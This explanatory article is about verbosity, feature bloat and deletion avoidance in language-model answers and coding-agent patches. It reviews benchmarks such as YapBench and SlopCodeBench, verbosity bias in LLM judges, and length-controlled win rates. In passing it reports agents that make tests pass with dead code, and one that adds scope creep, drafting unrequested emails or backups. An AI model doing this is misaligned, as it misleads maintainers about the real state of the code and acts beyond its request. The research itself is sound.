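# Verbosity and feature bloat in language model outputs: why models add rather than remove, and how to counter it

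## What counts as unnecessary output

Language models often produce text or code that the user neither requested nor needs. In written answers, this is excess length, anything beyond the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and sufficient. In software, it is feature bloat, meaning functions, options, checks or files that nobody asked for and the task does not need. Models may also keep code that the intended change requires removing, which is called deletion avoidance.

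Suppose someone asks what year the Suez Canal opened. "1869" is a complete answer, but a model returns four paragraphs. The first restates the question and calls the canal a landmark of engineering, the second describes the digging, the third gives the year, and the fourth covers modern shipping and offers to say more. Even if all of this is true, the reader has to search for the year.

In the other case, an online shop charges its members too little because of one line:

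```python
def checkout(cart):
    total = cart.discounted_total()   # already includes the member discount
    total = total * 0.9               # bug: takes the discount off again
    return total
```

The fix is to delete the line marked as the bug. A model keeps it and puts a condition around it:

```python
    if not cart.discount_applied:
        total = total * 0.9
```

For this to work, the model also adds a line elsewhere that sets `discount_applied` to true whenever the program calculates a discounted total. The price is now right and the tests pass. But the condition can never hold, so the multiplication never runs, and the next programmer to open the file will have to work out when a cart might arrive without its discount. (It can't.)

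*Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) describes a similar case from a real project. Doernenburg was using AI tools to extend CCMenu, a small Mac application that shows the status of software builds. The generated functions required an access token that was meant to be optional, so the program would not compile. When Doernenburg pasted the error message back into the tool, it inserted an empty string where the code called one of the functions, a repair that every other call would also need. The right fix was to add a single question mark to each function's declaration. Doernenburg calls the story an anecdote, and the model used, Claude Sonnet 3.5, is long out of date. The later Sonnet 4.5 wrote better code that needed less rework, but it was still "by no means high quality code".

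### Length, density, unrequested content and missing deletions

Complaints about verbosity run together four different things, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

Output isn't unnecessary just because it is long. A 2,000-word comparison of mortgage types may contain nothing to cut if the reader is about to choose a mortgage, while the four paragraphs on the canal are nearly all excess.

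Density is how much a reader has to unpack from each sentence. It matters here because the lazy way to shorten a text is to pack the same content into fewer words. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide to one of the company's recent models, offers users a sample instruction for the model to drop details that would not change what the reader does next, and not to compress the writing into fragments, abbreviations and chains of arrows. Dense prose can also be long. *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1*, a tutorial from DAIR.AI Academy, describes a later model that may write long sentences and put too many ideas in a paragraph.

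Even brief unrequested content can be a nuisance. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 occasionally drafts an email nobody asked for, or makes a backup copy of a project's code as a precaution. Some unrequested content is welcome, though. A programmer who asks for a bug fix rarely mentions a test, yet most reviewers would want one that catches the bug if it returns. The definition of feature bloat therefore covers only additions that nobody asked for and the task does not need.

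A missing deletion is harder to spot because the fault is in code that the change didn't touch. In the shop example, the model's change adds three lines and removes one, which looks modest to anyone checking its size. An instruction to keep changes small can even discourage deletion, since removing an obsolete 300-line module is a large change even though it makes the program smaller.

### How a model comes to write an answer or a patch

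A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer one or a punctuation mark. It calculates how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation until it picks a special end marker. No separate step fixes the length in advance. Operators can set a cap, but that does not make an answer concise. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* explains that the response stops when it reaches the cap.

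In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text and code, and adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions. The developer then fine-tunes it on requests paired with good replies, and the model learns to answer in the usual form and at the usual length.

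Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, which produces preference data. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to score answers the way those people would, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. If the raters tend to prefer longer answers, which is called length bias, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher and the language model learns to write them. For code, developers can also use an automatic reward, such as whether a program passes its tests. On its own, such a reward is the same whether the model deletes the line in the shop example or wraps a condition around it.

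Once a model is in use, an operator can shape its output mainly through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Anthropic's guide gives a one-sentence example that assigns the model the role of a coding assistant specializing in Python. Anthropic publishes the current and past system prompts of its consumer Claude applications, but not that of Claude Code, its tool for programmers (Willison, 2026).

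Claude Code is a coding agent, a language model that reads, edits and runs code, using test results to decide what to try next. It works in a repository, which stores a project's files and their history, and it produces a patch, the set of lines added and deleted by one change. According to *Software Engineering at Google*, human engineers at the company upload a patch with a description, and a review tool displays it as a diff, a comparison with the existing code. A diff typically shows an altered line as one deletion and one addition. If a human maintainer has already made the same change, their patch is a reference for how much code the task needed.

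### Why engineers prefer less code

The preference for small programs is much older than language models. In *Software Aging*, Parnas (1994) observed that programs grow as they age because programmers find it easiest to build a feature by writing fresh code. To change what is already there, they would first have to understand it, and old code is often confusing and badly documented. Over several years, a program can grow ten or a hundred times larger. A change that once affected one or two places then affects many, and they are harder to find. Parnas called changes by people who do not know the original design "ignorant surgery". After enough of them, a maintainer has to know both the design's rules and all the exceptions. The condition in the shop example is such an exception, because totals carry the discount but one function checks whether they do.

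A year later the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth published "A Plea for Lean Software". Hubert (2024), in *A 2024 Plea for Lean Software*, recalls that Wirth was complaining about programs that needed megabytes, when his own Oberon operating system, including an editor and compiler, fitted in 200 kilobytes. Wirth put much of the blame on time pressure, which discourages designers from improving an acceptable solution and encourages quick additions. Hubert adds that security risk depends on both how many flaws the code contains per line and how much code an attacker can reach, so a program with few flaws per line is still exposed if it has millions of lines.

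"You aren't gonna need it", or yagni, gives programmers a practical rule, which neither complaint does. It comes from Extreme Programming, a method that broke with the careful up-front planning of the late 1990s, and it forbids building a capability now just because the software will presumably need it later. *Yagni* (Fowler, 2015) illustrates the costs of doing so with an imaginary ship insurer that needs storm pricing today and expects to need piracy pricing in six months. If the piracy threat disappears, the two months spent on piracy pricing are wasted (the cost of build). If the forecast is right, the storm product still reaches customers two months late (the cost of delay), and the unused piracy code complicates every feature written in the meantime (the cost of carry). If the team learns by then that it built the feature badly, it must also fix it (the cost of repair).

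Fowler estimates that the odds of such a feature being unnecessary are at least two in three, based on an analysis at Microsoft in which only a third of new features improved the measures they were meant to improve. The inference is loose, because customers may require a feature that doesn't improve a measure. The case for yagni rests mostly on testimony from practitioners. In *You Arent Gonna Need It*, an early wiki page about the rule, Hodges and Jeffries looked back at a system of their own. They regretted an oversized framework, over-engineered classes and late cleanup, but found no case where they wished they had put in something for later use. Fowler grants that the rule sometimes fails and leaves a team with a difficult change that would have been easy earlier, but has the impression that this is rare.

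Language models remove almost all the effort of writing code, which would make yagni obsolete if the rule were only about saving effort. Kent Beck, who coined the phrase, rejects that reading in *The Cost YAGNI Was Never About*. The essay's central argument, which he had a model write, is that building structure early uses up the option of building the right structure once the need is known. The team then has to work around the wrong structure and later remove it. An agent could make the removal easy too, but only if it readily deletes code, and the agent in the shop example did the opposite.

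Once code is written, it has to be maintained, and most of that work falls on people other than the author. They have to read it, and Google's book estimates that code written once may be read hundreds or thousands of times. They have to test it, since every added or changed line can introduce a new defect, as Google's *Simplicity*, a chapter on running reliable services, points out. They have to work around it whenever something nearby changes. Removing it later also takes work, because by then other code may depend on it in unplanned ways. Google's chapter on retiring old systems starts from the premise that "code is a liability, not an asset", and mentions engineers who resisted a removal with the words "I like this code!" *Simplicity* is most critical of code that stays in place behind a switch that is always off, which it compares to a time bomb, and the dead multiplication in the shop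 example is a small case of the same problem.

Two habits limit these problems. One is refactoring, which Fowler (2004) defines in *Definition Of Refactoring* as restructuring a program internally to make it easier to understand and modify, without changing what it does for its users. Fowler argues that yagni depends on refactoring, because a team can wait to add a feature only if its code is easy to change. The other habit is to submit small changes that a colleague can review. According to Google's *Small CLs* (a CL is a changelist, roughly a patch), 100 lines is usually a reasonable size and 1,000 is usually too large, and reviewers may reject a change for its size alone. Google's reviewer guide, in the copy hosted by Advinans, asks reviewers to be especially vigilant about over-engineering, which includes adding functions the system does not currently need.

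The two habits can conflict. An engineer who tidies the surrounding file while fixing a bug improves the code but makes the fix harder to review, and harder to undo if it goes wrong. Google recommends putting substantial refactoring in a separate change from bug fixes. A coding agent can apply the same principle by deleting whatever the requested change makes wrong or useless and leaving other cleanup for another patch.

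### Where more text or more code is justified

A preference for less output needs limits, because taken literally it would favor a one-word answer to everything. This is clearest in teaching. A student who asks how to solve an equation wants the steps, so a reply that gives only the solution doesn't help.

Safety checks can also be unnecessary, depending on where they are. Anthropic's sample instruction for Claude Fable 5 is to validate at system boundaries, where data arrives from users or outside services, and not to add checks for situations that cannot occur. In the shop, code that receives a voucher number typed by a customer should check it, whether or not anyone asked, but repeating the check deep inside the program after the number has passed is bloat.

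Readers who are new to the work also need more explanation. An agent's final report may go to someone who saw none of the steps, and for that case Anthropic's sample wording is "If you have to choose between short and clear, choose clear." Similarly, when a reviewer can't see why a correct line of code is there, Google's book calls this a sign that the code needs better structure or better comments, and a comment makes the file longer.

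A model should therefore aim for a sufficient answer rather than the shortest one. How much is enough depends on the request and who made it. "1869" is enough for someone settling a bet, but a pupil who mentions an essay on why the canal mattered could use some of those four paragraphs.

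## Measuring excess length in answers

To test whether a change made a model less wordy, an evaluator can choose requests for which a short answer is enough, write the shortest sufficient answer to each, and measure how much longer the model's answer is. The evaluator then reports the median excess separately for each type of request, since a model that answers factual questions in one word may still add an unnecessary explanation to a one-line command. Average length is an unsuitable measure because it also falls when the model leaves out something the reader needed.

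### A worked case: YapBench

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) introduces YapBench, a benchmark of 304 prompts in three categories. Sixty prompts, such as "42", "help" or a row of emoticons, give the model almost no information, so the right reply is a brief acknowledgment or request for clarification. Another 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one command or one line of code.

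For each prompt they wrote a baseline, the shortest sufficient answer. Where several short answers would do, they took the most common one. If reviewers kept disagreeing about what was sufficient, they rewrote the prompt or dropped it. The score for one answer is then

```
excess = max(0, L − B)
```

where L is the length of the model's answer in characters and B is the length of the baseline. For "Who wrote 1984?" the baseline is "George Orwell", which is 13 characters with the space. Suppose a model replies "George Orwell wrote the novel 1984, which came out in 1949." That is 59 characters, so the excess is 59 − 13 = 46. Any answer of 13 characters or fewer scores zero.

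Characters are a better unit than tokens here because different models split the same text into different tokens. When baselines are tiny, subtracting the baseline's length from the answer's length also works better than dividing by it. Borisov and colleagues give the baseline for the freezing point of water in Celsius as "0°C" in one example and "0" in another. Using "0" instead of "0°C" raises the difference by two characters but triples the ratio.

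A model's score in each category is its median excess, so that a few runaway answers don't dominate. The overall index is the plain average of the three medians. Borisov and colleagues ran 76 models at the end of 2025, counting a model twice if they tried it with and without its reasoning mode. These are some of the results, in characters:

| Model | Almost empty prompts | Single facts | One-line code | Overall index |
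|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 539.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest model in the table, was the briefest of all 76. The scores for each type of prompt are more informative than the overall index. GPT-5 had the lowest excess of any model on single facts, and its middling index comes almost entirely from its replies to prompts like "42". GPT-4o was about as brief as Claude Opus 4.5 on single facts but typically added nearly 400 characters to a line of code, so it would suit a trivia app better than a coding assistant.

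The data only weakly support the idea that models have grown wordier over time, even though the older GPT-3.5 Turbo came first. Among the 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between release date and excess length was 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation. Even with no trend, a correlation of that size would turn up by chance more than one time in ten. Differences between neighboring ranks don't mean much either. GLM-4.7 came fourth with an index of 66.3, but the margin of error was about 41 characters either way.

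Borisov and colleagues keep a live leaderboard for newer models. The published scores predate all of today's leading models, so a team choosing a model now should check the leaderboard or run the prompts itself, which is easy because the prompts are public.

YapBench doesn't check whether answers are correct. If a model answered "Tolkien" when asked who wrote *1984*, it would get a perfect score of zero. Borisov and colleagues reply that the questions are too easy for this to matter. That is fair for the core answer, but the extra text can also be wrong. In one of their examples, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury as the smallest planet and gave its diameter as 4,879 km, but then added that Pluto is larger, even though it gave Pluto's diameter as 2,377 km.

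The benchmark also contains no prompts that deserve a detailed answer, so it can't detect when a fix for verbosity has made answers too short. A model that answered everything in five words would score near the top. Borisov and colleagues plan to add a control set of prompts that do deserve detail. The current prompts are all in English, none follows an earlier conversation, and the models ran without a system prompt. A deployed assistant usually has one and may behave quite differently.

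### What the surplus consists of

A character count can't distinguish a useful caveat from "I hope that helps!", so someone has to read the answers and label their parts to decide what to cut. Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) did this in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, after comparing answers from 12 models with reference answers on five sets of mostly factual questions. The models' answers were nearly always longer. On questions that people had typed into Google, GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 142 tokens and the reference answers averaged 27.

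Some of the larger gaps probably occur because the model fails to stop, which advice about concise writing won't fix. On questions about tweets, for example, Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini averaged 1,672 tokens against a reference length of 4, close to the 2,000-token limit at which the software cut it off.

Poddar and colleagues read 300 responses to draw up six categories of content. Two of them then labeled 500 more responses, passage by passage.

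| Category | Example | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal answer | "Paris", when the user asks for the capital of France | 42% |
| Additional helpful information | A remark that Paris is a center of art and culture | 21% |
| Reasoning or explanation | The steps for adding 2 and 2 | 11.5% |
| Conversational phrases | "I hope that helps!" | 5% |
| Redundant information | A closing summary of the same answer | about 2% (the remainder) |
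| Irrelevant information | American recipes, after a question about who discovered America | 18% |

The percentages describe models that are now obsolete. Much of the irrelevant text came from the Phi-3 and Llama 3 families, and a current model is unlikely to add unrelated recipes. The categories are still useful because they separate text that can be cut from almost any answer (the last three rows) from text whose value depends on the reader. In the canal answer from the previous section, the offer to say more is conversational, while the paragraph on modern shipping is additional information that a pupil might want. In this sample, the newer models gave more additional information and explanation than the older ones, so the excess in a current model's answers will probably be of those two kinds.

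Labeling responses by hand takes time. On the 50 responses that both annotators labeled, their agreement was 0.764, where 1 is perfect. They disagreed most about redundancy, where repeated and new material were mixed. When Poddar and colleagues had GPT-4o do the labeling with a detailed prompt, it scored only 0.391. A newer model may do better, but a team should compare its labels with human ones before relying on them.

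They also found that in about 19% of responses the minimal answer did not come at the start, usually because pleasantries came first. That suggests another easy measurement, the number of characters before the answer. Readers can stop early if the extra text comes after the answer, but they have to get through any that comes before it.

### Density

A lower character count may only mean that the prose has become denser, so density needs a measure of its own.

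In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) compared human and model prose at roughly equal length. They took 12,000 human texts, ranging from podcast transcripts to academic articles, and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave a model the first passage, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the result with the human's second passage. GPT-4o used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often as the human writers, and present participial clauses 5.3 times as often. In one of its sentences, two participial clauses each add a statement to the main one: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows."

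Reinhart and colleagues also compared versions of Llama 3 from before and after training to follow instructions. Only the earlier versions used these features at close to human rates. At least for Llama, then, the dense style comes from instruction training rather than from imitating dense text on the internet.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays people wrote with a model had 14% more nouns, 33% more adjectives and half as many pronouns as essays they wrote themselves. Asking the model for minimal edits did not prevent the shift. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that model-written scientific text has fewer stopwords, small words such as "the" and "of" that space out ideas for the reader.

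Length and density can vary independently, as a comparison of peer reviews in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) shows. Human reviews averaged 155 words, while the averages for 12 models ranged from 194 (Llama 3.3 70B) to 516 (Claude Haiku 4.5). The Flesch-Kincaid scale uses sentence and word length to estimate the years of schooling needed to read a text. Judging the models by length alone would favor Llama, even though its reviews scored 25.4 on this scale, compared with 13.7 for Claude's and 13.1 for the human reviews.

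The Flesch-Kincaid formula is crude. It can count a bulleted list without full stops as one long sentence, so a surprising score is a reason to read the text. It also doesn't detect undefined abbreviations or missing steps. A better test for those is to give the answer to someone who hasn't seen the conversation and ask what it means.

### Why an LLM judge is a poor instrument here

Reading answers by hand is slow, so teams often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares other models' outputs. This is risky when measuring excess length, because many judges favor longer answers.

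Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to creative writing prompts. It tended to pick the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. Because the longer answers may have been better, they also used a dataset in which people had already marked the more helpful of two conversations. GPT-4 mostly agreed with people who had chosen the longer text, but agreed much less often with those who had chosen the shorter. Saito and colleagues measure the bias as the judge's error rate when people preferred the shorter text minus its error rate when they preferred the longer. The difference was 0.328 for GPT-4, or about 33 percentage points, and 0.428 for GPT-3.5.

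The people in that dataset also tended to prefer longer answers, so a judge that matched their choices exactly would score zero on this measure and still reward length.

Newer judges differ a good deal in how much they favor longer answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) wrote 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the correct verdict was a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly toward the shorter answer at −0.12, a net difference of six pairs. When the shorter answer was instead truncated and incomplete, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time, so a good judge can tell padding from substance in clear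 cases.

Formatting had a larger effect than length. Given the same content with and without markdown (headings, bullets and bold type), four of the five judges strongly preferred the markdown version, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. On a sample of the same pairs, two human annotators chose markdown only 57% of the time. So a team could lower its model's scores just by removing needless headings and bullets from the answers.

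Soumik counts a tie as the right verdict on a padded answer and its shorter original, which makes sense when comparing only their content. But a judge that is unbiased by this standard is of limited use to someone trying to remove padding, because for that purpose the shorter answer should win.

### Correcting win rates for length

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to correct a judge's bias toward longer answers. It is now mainly of historical interest, but its logic still matters to anyone who reports win rates. The AlpacaEval benchmark used GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The model's score was its win rate, the average probability that the judge would prefer its answer. The designers did not correct for length at first because people showed a similar bias. *Length-Controlled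 AlpacaEval* then showed how easily a developer could exploit that bias. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition, but its score fell to 22.9% when it was told to be concise and rose to 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. They fit this equation to the judge's past verdicts:

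```
P(win) = logistic( (θm − θb) + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψm − ψb) · γx )
```

Here θm − θb is the general difference in quality between the model m and the baseline b. ΔL is the difference in length between their two answers, s is the typical size of such differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so going from 100 extra words to 200 matters more than going from 1,000 to 1,100. In the last term, γx is the difficulty of instruction x, and ψm − ψb is how differently the two models respond to difficulty. The logistic function turns the total into a probability, with a total of zero giving 50%. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the probabilities over all the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

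After the correction, the baseline model's score ranged only from 41.9% when concise to 51.6% when verbose. The correlation between the ranking of models and that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The corrected score could still be manipulated somewhat. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing only the length requested in the prompt moved one model's corrected score between 23% and 29%.

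Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that the correction removes the wrong thing, because longer answers win largely by carrying more information. GPT-4's answer repeated three times lost to the original, as did answers padded with broad, unrelated detail. Answers that were longer because the prompt asked for thorough coverage won. The paper splits quality into "desirability", which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency, and "information mass", which grows with length.

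Hu and colleagues then asked people to compare the same answers, and the raters preferred GPT-4's concise answers to its ordinary ones only 10.8% of the time. The judge's raw win rate for the concise answers was 16.0%, and the length-controlled rate was 35.2%, so the correction made them look far more popular than they were. Hu and colleagues recommend comparing each answer with a reference of similar length instead. With that change, the judge's results were within about a percentage point of the human ratings.

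This finding counts against the assumption that users want less text. It is consistent with the higher correlation with Chatbot Arena, because a correction can improve the ranking of many models and still misjudge one model under different instructions. But it means that a judge's low preference for short answers isn't always a defect.

It also doesn't show that the extra information was needed. Many AlpacaEval tasks benefit from detail, and a rater comparing two answers side by side has no other task waiting. Hu and colleagues give a counterexample in which a model, asked whether a tweet was offensive, produced more than 500 words of deliberation. GPT-4 preferred that answer, but the human raters preferred a much shorter one. Their information mass metric doesn't capture this difference, because a fact adds to it whether or not the reader has any use for it. A preference test shows which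 answer people like better, but measuring how much of an answer is surplus still requires comparing it with a sufficient one.

### A protocol for a team

The steps below should take a small team a day or two. The sample sizes are rules of thumb.

1. Take about 100 real requests for which a short answer suffices, in the languages the users write in, and sort them into three or four types. Add 30 requests that deserve detail, as a control.
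2. Have two people independently write the shortest sufficient answer to each short request. If they can't agree on one, drop the request. For the control requests, list the points a good answer must include.
3. Run the old and new versions of the assistant with the system prompt that users actually get. Save only the visible text.
4. Check each answer for errors, including errors in the extra text, and for missing points. Report these failures separately, and compare lengths only on requests that both versions answered adequately.
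5. Strip the markdown, compute max(0, L − B), and report the median for each type of request. Add the 90th percentile, since a median hides the occasional essay.
6. Label 50 answers by hand with the six categories, and note how many characters come before the answer itself.
7. Give 20 of the shortened answers to someone who hasn't seen the requests, and ask for a restatement in their own words. If they struggle, the new version may be compressing its answers instead of cutting them.
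8. Use an LLM judge only after testing it on padded and unpadded versions of the same answer, in both orders. If it prefers the padded ones, or can't tell the difference, leave it out.

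## Measuring excess in code

An evaluator can write the shortest sufficient version of a short answer, but can rarely do so for a change to a large codebase. Tests don't detect the excess either, since the useless condition in the online shop passes them. Researchers have instead compared an agent's patch with the one a human maintainer wrote, tracked how a program changes as an agent keeps extending it, and searched the histories of real projects for changes since AI tools arrived.

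### Patch size against the developer patch

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent receives the issue text and a copy of the repository from before the fix. Its patch counts as correct if all the unit tests pass, including some the agent could not see. Since a maintainer has already fixed each issue, every task comes with a developer patch, which is the closest thing code has to a baseline answer.

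Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared the two for models on the benchmark's public leaderboard. They kept only the agent patches that passed the tests. From both patches they then removed new files, files in languages other than Python, and changes to tests. What remained gave the bloat ratio:

```
bloat ratio = characters in the agent's patch / characters in the developer patch
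```

Wang and colleagues divide the length of an agent's patch by the length of the maintainer's fix for the same bug, and count the patch as bloated when the ratio exceeds 1.5. For example, a 700-character patch for a bug the maintainer fixed in 400 characters has a ratio of 1.75. More than 15% of every model's passing patches were bloated. Models that solved more issues did not write leaner patches, and newer models tended to write larger ones.

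Two LLM judges, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, examined every passing patch that was longer than the developer's to identify what the extra characters were. They chose from five causes and could pick several for one patch.

| Cause | Example | Share of the longer patches |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose implementation | A hand-written loop where a built-in function would do | about 60% |
| Scope creep | Reformatting nearby code, or adding a feature nobody requested | 50–65% |
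| Overly defensive code | Catching an error that the developer patch trusts won't occur | 20–30% |
| Excessive documentation | Comments that explain obvious code | 20–30% |
| Over-engineering | A new class or option that the fix does not need | about 10% |

These figures are a better measure of how the patches differ than of waste. The judges had to assume that the developer patch was "the minimal, optimal solution" and name at least one cause, so a judge that considered the extra code useful had no way to report it. If the maintainer forgot to handle an empty list and the agent added a check for it, the check counted as overly defensive. Changing a file that the maintainer hadn't changed counted as scope creep. There is also no separate category for edits that an agent makes while searching for a solution and never removes.

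Two passing patches may behave differently. Wang and colleagues had the same judges compare behavior, and both flagged at least one functional difference in 57% of the passing patches. About 20% lacked something the developer patch provided, and more than 10% made unrelated changes. Omitting part of the fix makes a patch shorter, which improves its bloat ratio even though the patch is worse.

Excluding new files from the comparison makes sense because a throwaway script for reproducing the bug could be longer than the fix. But it also leaves out any unrequested file that a user would have to find and delete, so a team that cares about feature bloat should count new files separately.

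The ratio is least reliable when the right change is a deletion, because the text of a patch normally includes the lines it removes. Suppose a maintainer deletes an obsolete 300-line module, while an agent disables it by adding a three-line condition. If the lines are of similar length, the agent's ratio is about 0.01, which looks excellent even though all 300 unused lines remain in the program. Counting added and deleted lines separately makes the difference visible. Deletion recall, discussed later with the evidence on deletion avoidance, directly measures whether the agent removed what it should have.

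### The state of a program as it grows

On SWE-bench Verified, the agent makes one change to code that people wrote and never has to build on its own work. A solution that makes the next change harder therefore gets the same score as one that doesn't.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which an agent has to extend its own program. In each of its 36 problems, the agent starts from an empty directory, writes a program to a specification, and then extends that program to meet further specifications. The problems have three to eight stages each, called checkpoints, for a total of 196.

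In one problem, an agent has to build a tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool only has to find exact text and simple patterns in Python files. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searching by code structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters assumptions about Python through its first version will have to rework them at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

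The specifications define only the program's inputs and required outputs, so the agent has to choose the internal design. It never sees the tests. It also starts each checkpoint without the earlier conversation, so the code is its only record of past decisions.

Orlanski and colleagues score the code on two measures. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and is roughly one plus the number of places where the code branches or loops. Each function f then gets a mass that also depends on its length in source lines of code (SLOC):

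```
mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

erosion = total mass of functions with CC above 10 / total mass of all functions
```

Take a program with two functions. The first has 100 lines and a complexity of 20, so its mass is 20 × √100 = 200. The second has 25 lines and a complexity of 4, so its mass is 4 × √25 = 20. Only the first is above the threshold, so erosion is 200 / 220 = 0.91.

Because erosion is a share, it can fall while the program gets worse. If an agent adds ten small functions that nobody needs, each with a mass of 20, the total mass rises to 420 and erosion drops to 200 / 420 = 0.48. Splitting the large function into three, none of them above the threshold, would bring erosion to zero without making the program shorter.

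The other measure is code verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns:

```
verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or belong to a duplicate / all lines of code
```

Verbosity is the fraction of a program's lines that match a pattern rule or are duplicated, and a line that does both counts once. If a 200-line program has 50 lines that match a rule and 40 duplicated lines, with 15 lines in both groups, its verbosity is 75 / 200 = 0.375. Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 pattern rules. Typical targets are a variable that the program uses only once, or several lines of comparisons where Python's built-in `min()` would do.

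#### Baseline results

Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models, most of them in their developer's own coding agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The prompt asked only for a program that met the specification. No model completed a problem with every test passing. The best, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests, including those from earlier checkpoints, at 14.8% of checkpoints.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs, and code verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions per program with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 at the start to 23.7 at the end. In one problem, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity from 13 to 92. The first version used Python's standard library to read command-line options, while the last used the agent's own loop, which handled each of seven options in two nearly identical branches.

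For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues scored 473 open-source Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks. The table gives the averages and lists two families of models from oldest to newest.

| Code | Verbosity | Erosion | Checkpoints with all tests passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human repositories | 0.19 | 0.34 | – |
| All agent checkpoints | 0.44 | 0.68 | – |
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 0.50 | 0.73 | 9.7% |
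| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.46 | 0.64 | 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 10.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 14.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 8.2% |

OpenAI's models improved on both measures over these releases, while Anthropic's got slightly worse, so newer models don't reliably write cleaner code. The two families ran in different coding agents, which may explain part of the difference.

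These results don't cover the current generation of models. In October 2026, the newest models on the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, were still GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6. The leaderboard's verbosity scores also differ from the paper's (0.27 for GPT 5.5, against 0.32), and it describes a larger set of rules than the paper does, 205 in all. Comparing a newer model with an older one therefore requires running both with the same version of the rules.

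#### How far the human comparison holds

The agents' code is probably more repetitive and more tangled than typical human code, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The agents wrote small programs from scratch, mostly command-line tools and web services, while most of the human code came from projects maintained for some time. Popularity doesn't explain the gap, since hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars on GitHub scored about the same as famous ones (0.21 for verbosity and 0.33 for erosion). The kind of program might explain part of it, because a command-line tool often has one large function that identifies the user's command. Nobody has reported a fair control, in which programmers would build the same 36 programs without knowing what the next specification would require.

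The growth rates are harder still to compare, because the agent figures are per checkpoint and the human figures are per sampled commit, with up to 30 commits taken at random from each project's history. A checkpoint adds a whole set of new features to a small program, whereas a single commit may barely alter a large one. Verbosity rose by 0.0144 per checkpoint in agent code and erosion by 0.0264, five to seven times the human repositories' medians of 0.0022 and 0.0053 per commit. Gradual decay is normal in human projects too. Among those with at least five sampled commits, 68% ended more verbose than they began.

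Orlanski and colleagues drew the pattern rules partly from wasteful code they had seen agents write, so the rules will match more agent code than human code. Human code may be wasteful in ways that no rule covers. The rules also account for most of the score. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, 24.9% of GPT 5.5's lines match a rule and only 4.7% are duplicates.

The growth in verbosity doesn't depend on the rules, however. Over the course of a problem, duplication grew by 96%, while the density of rule matches grew by only 0.3%. The agents wrote wasteful patterns at a steady rate from the first checkpoint, while copied code accumulated. This growth is a more secure finding than the gap between 0.44 and 0.19. Instructions to avoid such code lowered the starting level but generally didn't slow the growth, as the section on instructing agents explains. Duplication isn't always a mistake, though. Hugging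 Face's Transformers library has a verbosity of 0.45, above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

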